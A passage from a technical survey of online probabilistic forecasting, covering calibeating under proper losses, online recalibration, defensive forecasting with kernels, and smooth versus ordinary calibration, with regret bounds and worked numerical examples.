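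For example, two calibrated forecasters might predict rain for 100 days, half of them rainy. One says 90% on half the days and 10% on the other half. The other says 100% on 32 days, 0% on 32 days and 50% on 36 days. Both have a Brier score of 0.09, which is also their refinement score because they are calibrated. The *spherical loss* is $1-p_y/\sqrt{p_0^2+p_1^2}$, where $p_1$ is the forecast probability of rain, $p_0=1-p_1$, and $p_y$ is the probability given to what happened. Under this loss, the first forecaster loses 0.094 per day and the second 0.105. The forecasters tie under squared loss but not under spherical loss because the two losses value certain forecasts differently relative to fairly confident ones.

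Calibeating in general can fail this way, but the simple rule does not. Within a bin, forecasting the past frequency would have minimized past loss under every proper loss, so the rule is the same for all of them. Luo, Senapati and Sharan (2024) prove in *Optimal Multiclass U-Calibration Error and Beyond* that the rule's regret is at most $2+2G\ln T$ for every proper loss with slope at most $G$. They also give one such loss for which no algorithm can achieve regret below order $\log T$. Running the rule in each bin therefore calibeats under all these losses at once, as Foster and Hart prove directly.

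Losses with jumps are harder to handle. Suppose a person takes an umbrella only if the forecast is at least 50%, and loses 1 whenever the decision is wrong. An adversary can keep the past frequency near 50% and always choose the weather that makes the decision wrong. A person following the simple rule then loses 1 every day, but would lose only about half as much by always taking an umbrella or by never taking one. Chen and colleagues instead use a randomised algorithm by Luo, Senapati and Sharan, which achieves regret $\sqrt{mT}$ for all bounded proper losses simultaneously.

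The logarithmic loss, $-\ln p_y$, causes a different problem. After a run of dry days the simple rule announces 0%, and its loss is infinite if it then rains. Fichtl, Guzmán and Mehta (2026), in *Calibeating for General Proper Losses*, solve this by adding one imaginary occurrence of each outcome, so that the forecast after $s$ rainy days out of $k$ is $(s+1)/(k+2)$. They study a family of losses, the *Tsallis losses*, with a parameter $\alpha$ that runs from 1 for the logarithmic loss to 2 for squared loss. With $K$ possible outcomes, the regret is of order

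$$K+K^{2-\alpha}\log T$$

for every loss in the family, with the same forecasts. They suspect that the $K$ on its own is an artefact of the proof, since squared loss does not need it.

Fichtl and colleagues extend the online variance identity to any proper loss. Every such loss comes from a convex function, and the loss of a forecast is the gap, measured at the outcome, between the function and its tangent at the forecast. This gap is called a *Bregman divergence*, and it is the squared distance when the function is a parabola. Replacing the squared distances in the identity with Bregman divergences gives an exact formula for part of the regret.

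### Forecasts that are also calibrated

The corrected forecasts may still be miscalibrated. In the eight-day table, the new forecaster announces 67% and 33% once each, and its calibration error is 1.81 out of a total loss of 2.97. We could apply the rule again to the corrected forecasts, but the result might need correcting too, and the extra loss from learning would add up.

Foster and Hart stop this regress by running a separate forecast-hedging procedure within each bin of the old forecaster. The new forecaster then randomises between neighbouring grid values, as it must in order to guarantee calibration. With grid spacing $\varepsilon$, the excess over the refinement term and the ℓ2 calibration error are both of order

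$$\varepsilon^2T+\frac m\varepsilon\log T .$$

The best spacing makes both about $m^{2/3}T^{1/3}$, up to logarithms. Calibration therefore leads to a larger excess than the simple rule's, which is only $m\log T$.

They also have a deterministic version, whose forecasts satisfy a weaker, continuous form of calibration. In March 2026 they corrected an error in its proof. The proof spreads each round over several overlapping bins, so the forecasts within a bin vary slightly. They had originally confused the variance of the labels within a bin with that of the errors $y_t-p_t$. The two variances are equal when all the forecasts in a bin are equal, but not otherwise. The corrected proof uses a mixture of ever narrower bins, which makes the difference negligible. The simple rule and the randomised procedure do not depend on this step.

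Chen and colleagues reduce the price of calibration for binary labels. Their forecaster combines two sources of advice:

- **A reference forecast.** This comes from a calibeating algorithm, rounded at random to the grid.
- **A calibrating matrix.** This comes from the Blum-Mansour construction, with one copy of a regression algorithm for each grid value.

Following the reference forecast also corresponds to a matrix whose columns are all the same distribution. The forecaster takes a weighted average of the two matrices and draws its announcement from the stationary distribution of that average. Its expected loss in each round is then the same weighted average of the two sources' losses, so choosing the weight becomes a problem with two experts.

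The expert algorithm is deliberately lopsided. It starts with nearly all the weight on the reference forecast, and shifts weight to the matrix only as the matrix does better. Its regret against the reference forecast is at most a constant, while its regret against the matrix is of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$. The total bounds are therefore

$$O(1)+\varepsilon^2T\quad\text{above the reference forecaster's loss}$$

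and, for the calibration error, up to constants,

$$\sqrt{T\log T}+\frac1\varepsilon\log T+\varepsilon^2T .$$

With $\varepsilon=\sqrt{(\log T)/T}$, the grid has about 270 values for a million rounds. Rounding adds only $\log T$ to the total loss, and the copies add no more than the experts do. The new forecaster's excess over the refinement term is of order $m\log T$, which is the best possible, and its ℓ2 calibration error is about $\sqrt T$. With $N$ old forecasters, the excess grows by only $\log N$.

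A forecaster can achieve a calibration error of about $T^{1/3}$ if calibration is its only goal, so Chen and colleagues ask whether it can achieve both that rate and the logarithmic excess.

### Recalibration that only preserves the loss

A less ambitious goal is to make the forecasts calibrated without increasing their loss. The standard way to calibrate a trained classifier is *Platt scaling*, which fits an S-shaped curve that converts the classifier's scores into probabilities. It fits the curve to separate labelled examples, so it can fail if later data differ from them.

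In 2023 Chirag Gupta and Aaditya Ramdas proposed an online version of Platt scaling in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*. Because the Platt scaling curve may have the wrong shape for the data, they apply calibeating to its output. According to Chen and colleagues, this extra step guarantees calibration against an adversary while preserving predictive performance.

Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Sun (2023) study the general problem, *online recalibration*, in *Faster Recalibration of an Online Predictor via Approachability*. The new forecaster must have a small ℓ1 calibration error and a loss at most slightly above the old forecaster's. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. Copying the old forecasts preserves the loss, and a hedging procedure that ignores them is calibrated.

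Recalibration has a weaker benchmark than calibeating. If the old forecaster is the one who says 75% and 25% in the alternating rain, a recalibrated forecaster may still lose 1/16 per day, while a calibeating one must bring its loss close to 0. But recalibration doesn't require the old forecaster to repeat its forecasts, which matters for classifiers, whose scores may all be different.

An earlier method by Kuleshov and Ermon divides the old forecasts into intervals and runs a separate calibration algorithm in each. Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Sun use a single algorithm that controls the calibration gaps and the excess loss together. It relies on *Blackwell approachability*, a theorem about games with several simultaneous payoffs. With a parameter $\varepsilon$, their bounds per round are, up to constants,

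$$\varepsilon+\frac1{\sqrt{\varepsilon T}}\ \text{ for calibration,}\qquad \varepsilon^2+\frac1{\sqrt{\varepsilon T}}\ \text{ for the excess loss.}$$

They need a few hundred rounds to bring the excess loss below 0.1 per round, while the earlier method needs more than ten thousand.

A larger $\varepsilon$ lowers the bound on excess loss but raises the bound on calibration error. With $\varepsilon=T^{-1/3}$, both bounds are $T^{-1/3}$ per round. With $\varepsilon=T^{-1/5}$, the excess loss bound falls to $T^{-2/5}$, but the calibration bound rises to $T^{-1/5}$.

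*Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* (Hu, Tian and Yang, 2026) finds the best possible rate when the target is $\varepsilon$ for calibration error and $\varepsilon^2$ for excess loss. About $\varepsilon^{-3}$ rounds are enough, and no algorithm can reach the target in fewer, up to constants. The bounds of Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Sun give $\varepsilon^{-5}$ for this target, although Hu, Tian and Yang credit them with $\varepsilon^{-4}$. The improvement again comes from treating the two goals unequally. The new algorithm puts the larger learning error on calibration, where an error of $\varepsilon$ is allowed, to keep the excess loss within $\varepsilon^2$.

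Over $T$ rounds, this amounts to an ℓ1 calibration error of order $T^{2/3}$ and an excess loss of order $T^{1/3}$. A forecaster that only has to be calibrated can achieve a calibration error with an exponent slightly below 2/3, so preserving another forecaster's loss this closely makes calibration strictly harder.

Another way to get calibeating and calibration together is to apply the simple rule to the old forecasts and then recalibrate the result. A variant of the algorithm by Hu, Tian and Yang controls the ℓ2 calibration error for this purpose. The next table compares the methods for a single old forecaster with $m$ values and binary labels. It omits constants and logarithms that multiply powers of $T$.

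| Method | Excess over refinement | ℓ2 calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | $m\log T$ | no guarantee |
| Hedging within each old bin | $m^{2/3}T^{1/3}$ | $m^{2/3}T^{1/3}$ |
| Lopsided mixture | $m\log T$ | $T^{1/2}$ |
| Simple rule, then recalibration | $m\log T+T^{1/3}$ | $T^{1/3}$ |

Hu, Tian and Yang present the last line as a positive answer to Chen and colleagues' question. The answer is positive if the old forecaster uses about $T^{1/3}$ values, because $m\log T$ is then the larger term. With only a few values, the recalibration term is larger. For ten values and a million rounds, the smoothed rule's excess is at most about 31, while recalibration adds about 100, ignoring constants. In that case, the lopsided mixture still has the smaller excess, but its calibration error is larger.

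## Can calibration arguments give regret bounds, and can they avoid randomness?

Most of the constructions so far derive calibrated forecasts from a regret bound. *Defensive forecasting* works in the other direction. It chooses each forecast so that the forecaster's past errors cancel, and low regret follows from the cancellation. The method is deterministic, so it cannot guarantee ordinary calibration, but it does guarantee a smoothed version.

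### Setting a price that no gambler can exploit

*Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) describes the method as a game against a gambler. In each round the forecaster sells tickets at the price $p_t$, and each ticket pays $y_t$. The gambler decides in advance how many tickets, $S_t(p)$, to buy at each possible price $p$, where a negative number means selling. The gambler gains $S_t(p_t)(y_t-p_t)$.

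If $S_t$ is continuous, the forecaster can always find a price at which the gambler gains nothing:

- If $S_t(p)=0$ for some $p$, announce that $p$, and the gambler doesn't trade.
- If $S_t$ is positive everywhere, announce 1, because a ticket never pays more than 1.
- If $S_t$ is negative everywhere, announce 0, so that the gambler sells tickets for nothing.

Many laws of probability come with a betting strategy that makes a gambler rich if the law fails. A forecaster who keeps the gambler from getting rich therefore produces forecasts that obey the law on every sequence of labels.

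For calibration, the gambler bets that past errors will continue. A *kernel* $K$ measures how similar two pairs of forecast and covariate are, and the gambler's strategy is

$$S_t(p)=\sum_{s<t}K\bigl((p,x_t),(p_s,x_s)\bigr)(y_s-p_s).$$

This is positive if labels exceeded forecasts in similar past rounds. At a root, the errors in similar rounds cancel.

A simple kernel uses the grid of multiples of 10% and splits each round between the two grid values nearest to the forecast. A forecast of 43% counts as 0.7 of a round in the 40% bin and 0.3 in the 50% bin. Let $w_i(p)$ be the share that goes to bin $i$, and let $K(p,p')=\sum_iw_i(p)w_i(p')$. Then $S_t(p)$ interpolates linearly between the bins' past errors. If the 40% bin has had 3 more rainy days than forecast and the 50% bin has had 1 fewer, $S_t$ is zero at 47.5%. The defensive forecaster announces 47.5%, which is the average forecast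 under forecast-hedging, which would announce 40% with probability 1/4 and 50% with probability 3/4.

Vovk and colleagues tested the method with a different kernel on 1,000 random bits, followed by 1,000 zeros and 1,000 ones. On the random bits, its forecasts were almost indistinguishable from a running average. They fell fairly quickly after the switch to zeros, then rose after the switch to ones but paused near 1/2, the probability of a one in the first 1,000 rounds.

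### Why the accumulated error is of order √T

We can write every kernel as a product of feature vectors, $K(a,b)=\Phi(a)\cdot\Phi(b)$, where the vectors may be infinitely long. In the example, the features are the shares $w_i(p)$. Let

$$V_t=\sum_{s\le t}(y_s-p_s)\,\Phi(p_s,x_s)$$

be the accumulated error, and write $K_t$ for $K((p_t,x_t),(p_t,x_t))$. Expanding the square gives

$$\|V_t\|^2=\|V_{t-1}\|^2+2(y_t-p_t)S_t(p_t)+(y_t-p_t)^2K_t .$$

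The middle term is twice the gambler's gain, which is never positive. If $K_t$ never exceeds $c^2$, each round adds at most $c^2$ to the squared norm, so $\|V_T\|\le c\sqrt T$.

Vovk's *Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution* halves this bound by adding $K((p,x_t),(p,x_t))(\tfrac12-p)$ to $S_t(p)$, which pulls forecasts towards 1/2. Each round then adds at most $p_t(1-p_t)K_t$ to $\|V_T\|^2$, and $p_t(1-p_t)$ is at most 1/4. Vovk also proves that an adversary can make $\|V_T\|^2$ at least $\sum_{t=1}^T p_t(1-p_t)K_t$, whatever the forecaster does.

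In the example with shared bins, $c=1$, so the squares of the bins' total errors add up to at most $T/4$. After a million rounds, no bin has a total error above 500. If 100,000 rounds' worth of forecasts fall in the 40% bin, its average error is at most half a percentage point.

This is a smoothed form of calibration, because a round's share in a bin changes gradually with the forecast. With ordinary bins, a round belongs to a bin entirely or not at all, so $S_t$ would jump at the bin edges and might change sign without equaling zero anywhere.

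The bound also covers any function $f$ that is a linear combination of the features. Let $\|f\|$ be the length of the shortest coefficient vector that produces $f$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\Bigl|\sum_{t=1}^{T}f(p_t,x_t)(y_t-p_t)\Bigr|\le\frac c2\,\|f\|\sqrt T .$$

With one kernel that Vovk uses, the bound applies to all smooth functions of the forecast at once. If $f$ takes values between 0 and 1 and has slope at most 1, the right side is at most $0.82\sqrt T$. A tent-shaped function that picks out the forecasts within $\varepsilon$ of some value has $\|f\|\approx\sqrt{2/\varepsilon}$, so the bound becomes useless as the tent narrows to a single forecast. A kernel that also depends on the covariate gives a smoothed form of multicalibration.

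Passing such tests does not make forecasts useful. If $K$ always equals 1, the gambler looks only at the total error. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) shows that the forecaster can then predict 0 in the first round and the previous label in every later round. The sum of its forecasts always stays within 1 of the sum of the labels. If the labels are a million fair coin tosses, always forecasting 1/2 typically leaves a difference of about 500 between the two sums, but its squared loss is about half as large.

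Vovk finds it puzzling that defensive forecasts pass such tests better than the true probabilities would, since the true probabilities are surely more useful. In the coin example, the difference in usefulness shows up in squared loss, so it makes sense to choose a kernel that controls squared loss too.

### From small correlations to small regret

By the squared-error identity, the regret against a rule $f$ is at most

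$$2\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(f(x_t)-p_t\bigr)(y_t-p_t).$$

Regret is therefore small if the errors are nearly uncorrelated with both the rule and the forecasts themselves. For labels between $-Y$ and $Y$, Vovk, in *On-line regression competitive with reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, uses the kernel

$$K\bigl((p,x),(p',x')\bigr)=\frac{pp'}{Y^2}+k(x,x'),$$

where $k$ is a kernel on covariates with $k(x,x)\le c^2$. The function $f(x)-p$ then has squared length $\|f\|^2+Y^2$, and $K_t$ is at most $1+c^2$. With the pull towards the middle, which is now 0, the regret against every $f$ in the kernel's function space is at most

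$$2Y\sqrt{(1+c^2)(\|f\|^2+Y^2)\,T}.$$

Vovk bounds the two correlations separately and gets a slightly larger constant.

For linear rules, $k(x,x')=x\cdot x'$. In the earlier example with five covariates, 10,000 rounds, $Y=1$ and $\|\theta\|=2$, this bound is about 1,095, compared with about 50 for the Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth forecaster. The bound is larger because its argument drops the term $-\sum_t(f(x_t)-p_t)^2$, which comes from the curvature of squared loss.

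The bound improves when some rule fits well. Without the pull towards the middle, the accumulated error depends on the forecaster's own squared loss. Solving the resulting quadratic inequality bounds the regret by

$$2D\sqrt{L_T(f)}+4D^2,\qquad D^2=(1+c^2)(\|f\|^2+Y^2).$$

If a linear rule in the example is always right, the forecaster's total loss is at most 120, however long the game lasts.

For a finite list of rules, Perdomo and Recht keep the curvature by changing $S_t$. With the weights $w_t(f)$ of the aggregating algorithm, let

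$$G(p,y)=\sum_fw_t(f)\,e^{2[(p-y)^2-(f(x_t)-y)^2]}.$$

A forecast $p$ is safe if $G(p,0)$ and $G(p,1)$ are both at most 1. Hoeffding's lemma implies that $pG(p,1)+(1-p)G(p,0)\le1$ for every $p$. The forecaster therefore looks for a root of $G(p,1)-G(p,0)$, where the two values are equal and so at most 1. The regret is at most $(\ln N)/2$, as before. Solving for the root gives the aggregating algorithm's substitution rule, so this defensive forecaster and the aggregating algorithm are the same.

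The new proof also covers rules that react to the current forecast, such as one that adds a little to forecasts near 40%, as long as they do so continuously. Vovk calls such rules "second-guessing" experts.

### When the slower rate is worth having

The logarithmic bound applies when the covariates have few dimensions. For a general kernel, the corresponding bound is

$$a\|f\|^2+Y^2\ln\det\Bigl(I+\frac1aK_T\Bigr),$$

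where $K_T$ is the $T\times T$ table of similarities $k(x_s,x_t)$. Suppose each covariate has similarity 1 with itself and 0 with all others. The logarithm is then $T\ln(1+1/a)$, which for a fixed $a$ grows as fast as the number of rounds.

A forecaster who knows $T$ and a limit on $\|f\|$ can choose $a$ of order $\sqrt T$ and get a bound of $2Yc\|f\|\sqrt T$. Vovk proves that this bound is nearly optimal by showing that, for some kernels, an adversary can force regret of at least $2Yc\|f\|\sqrt T-c^2\|f\|^2$ against a rule of any given size $\|f\|$ up to $(Y/c)\sqrt T$. The $\sqrt T$ rate of defensive forecasting is therefore the best possible for rich classes, and the method does not require knowing $T$ or $\|f\|$.

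The bound holds however large $\|f\|$ is, so a forecaster with a sufficiently rich kernel can compete with every continuous rule in the long run. If the covariates stay in a bounded region, its average loss eventually exceeds that of any such rule by at most an arbitrarily small amount. This guarantee cannot extend to discontinuous rules, because the adversary who used binary search against the threshold rules can make it fail.

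A second advantage is that goals can be combined by adding kernels. Perdomo and Recht use

$$1+k_{\mathrm{smooth}}(p,p')+pp'+x\cdot x',$$

where $k_{\mathrm{smooth}}$ is the kernel for smooth functions of the forecast. A single forecaster then has regret of order $\sqrt T$ against linear rules and a smoothed calibration error of order $\sqrt T$. The Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth forecaster guarantees only low regret.

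Defensive forecasting with $d$ features is also fast. The forecaster stores the vector $V_{t-1}$, so it can evaluate $S_t(p)$ in about $d$ operations. Halving the interval 20 times locates a root to within a millionth. With a general kernel, however, each evaluation has to go through all past rounds.

*Defensive forecasting for linear protocols*, by Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues, extends the method to events with more than two outcomes.

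### How smoothing gets around the impossibility result

No deterministic forecaster can guarantee ordinary calibration against an adversary who makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Vovk and colleagues, who credit this adversary to Dawid, point out that defensive forecasts approach 50% against it. Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, give a simple forecaster that also stays near 50%, announcing 50.01% on odd days and 49.99% on even days. The adversary therefore makes odd days dry and even days rainy, and the forecasts in each bin are off by about 50 percentage points. But if we pool all forecasts near 50%, half of those days are rainy and the errors cancel.

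A continuous test function gives nearly equal weights to 49.99% and 50.01%, so it cannot separate the rainy days from the dry ones. Defensive forecasting ensures that such errors cancel against every adversary.

Foster and Hart define *smooth calibration* by comparing, for each forecast, the weighted average label with the weighted average forecast, where rounds with similar forecasts get the most weight. Defensive forecasting directly controls the sums $\sum_tf(p_t)(y_t-p_t)$, and the condition on these sums is called *weak calibration*. *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium* (Kakade and Foster, 2004) uses a deterministic algorithm that is weakly calibrated.

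Foster and Hart show that the two conditions are essentially equivalent, though the error bound gets worse. If the sums are at most $\varepsilon T$ for all functions with values between 0 and 1 and slope at most $L$, the smooth calibration error per round is at most about $4\sqrt{L\varepsilon}$. For $L=20$ and $\varepsilon=0.0001$, this bound is about 0.18.

### Regression on the forecast itself

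Online least squares can also produce weakly calibrated forecasts, if the forecast is one of its own covariates. Suppose we want the errors to be uncorrelated with $d$ continuous test functions $f_1,\dots,f_d$ of the forecast and covariate. Foster and Kakade run ridge regression with the inputs

$$\bigl(p,\;f_1(p,x_t),\dots,f_d(p,x_t)\bigr).$$

The past rounds determine the coefficients $\theta_t$, but the regression's prediction now depends on the number $p$ that the forecaster is about to announce. The forecaster therefore looks for a $p$ that equals the regression's prediction, clipped to $[0,1]$. Such a $p$ always exists because the prediction changes continuously with $p$. If the test functions depend only on the covariate, the solution before clipping is

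$$p_t=\frac{\sum_{i\ge1}\theta_{t,i}f_i(x_t)}{1-\theta_{t,0}} .$$

With $p$ among the inputs, the comparator class contains the rule $p+\beta f_i$ for every number $\beta$. This is the correction that the squared-error argument needs, and ordinary regression does not include it. Let $R_i=\sum_tf_i(y_t-p_t)$ and $n_i=\sum_tf_i^2$. The regret bound for ridge regression gives

$$2\beta R_i-\beta^2(n_i+1)\le1+2(d+1)\ln(T+1),$$

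and the best choice of $\beta$ turns this into

$$|R_i|\le\sqrt{(n_i+1)\bigl(1+2(d+1)\ln(T+1)\bigr)} .$$

So logarithmic regret becomes a correlation of order $\sqrt{T\ln T}$. This is slightly worse than the defensive bound, but it shrinks for smaller groups. With five groups and a million rounds, the regression bound on the total error for a group with 1,000 rounds is about 409. The defensive bound with the same five test functions is 1,118, which is more than the size of the group. For a group with half the rounds, the regression bound is about 9,100, and the defensive bound is still 1,118.

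Foster and Hart extend the method to all functions with a given maximum slope by approximating them with combinations of finitely many functions. They modify the Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth forecaster to discount old rounds and use only a fixed number of recent ones. Their forecasts are deterministic and lie on a finite grid. If each forecast consists of several numbers, the forecaster has to find a fixed point in several dimensions, which is much harder than searching along a line.

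Because the forecasts are deterministic, the guarantee still holds if people see each forecast before they act. Suppose that publishing a forecast $p$ of the share of seats taken makes the actual share $0.9-0.6p$. Smooth calibration then forces most forecasts to be close to 56%, the only forecast that comes true after people react to it. Foster and Hart use the same property to show that if all players respond to smoothly calibrated forecasts of each other's play, they are close to a Nash equilibrium most of the time.

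### What smooth calibration gives up

Smoothing lets large errors at neighbouring forecasts cancel, which can mislead anyone whose decision changes abruptly at a threshold. In an example by Foster and Hart, it rains on 10 of the 200 days with a forecast of 30.01%, and on 80 of the 100 days with a forecast of 29.99%. Overall it rains on 90 of the 300 days, or 30%, so the forecasts are smoothly calibrated.

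Suppose carrying an umbrella has a loss of 0.3 and getting wet has a loss of 1, so carrying one is better when the chance of rain is above 30%. Someone who follows the forecasts carries an umbrella on the 200 mostly dry days and gets wet on 80 others, for a total loss of 140. Always carrying an umbrella and never carrying one would each have a total loss of 90. With ordinary calibration, following the forecasts could not do worse than either.

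A small amount of randomness restores ordinary calibration. Perdomo and Recht compute a deterministic forecast for smooth test functions, then randomly round it to one of the two neighbouring grid values. The adversary may know the unrounded forecast but not the result of the rounding. With grid spacing $1/N$ and $N=T^{1/3}$, they keep the total error in each bin to at most order $T^{2/3}$.

The kernel with shared bins gives the same rate for the sum over all bins. Announce each neighbouring value with a probability equal to its share of the round. The expected ℓ1 calibration error is then at most

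$$\frac12\sqrt{(N+1)T}+\sqrt{\frac{(N+1)T}2}+\frac T{2N} .$$

The first term comes from the errors in the shared bins, the second from randomness in the draws, and the third from moving forecasts to the grid. For a million rounds and a grid of whole percentages, the bound is about 17,100, or 0.017 per round.
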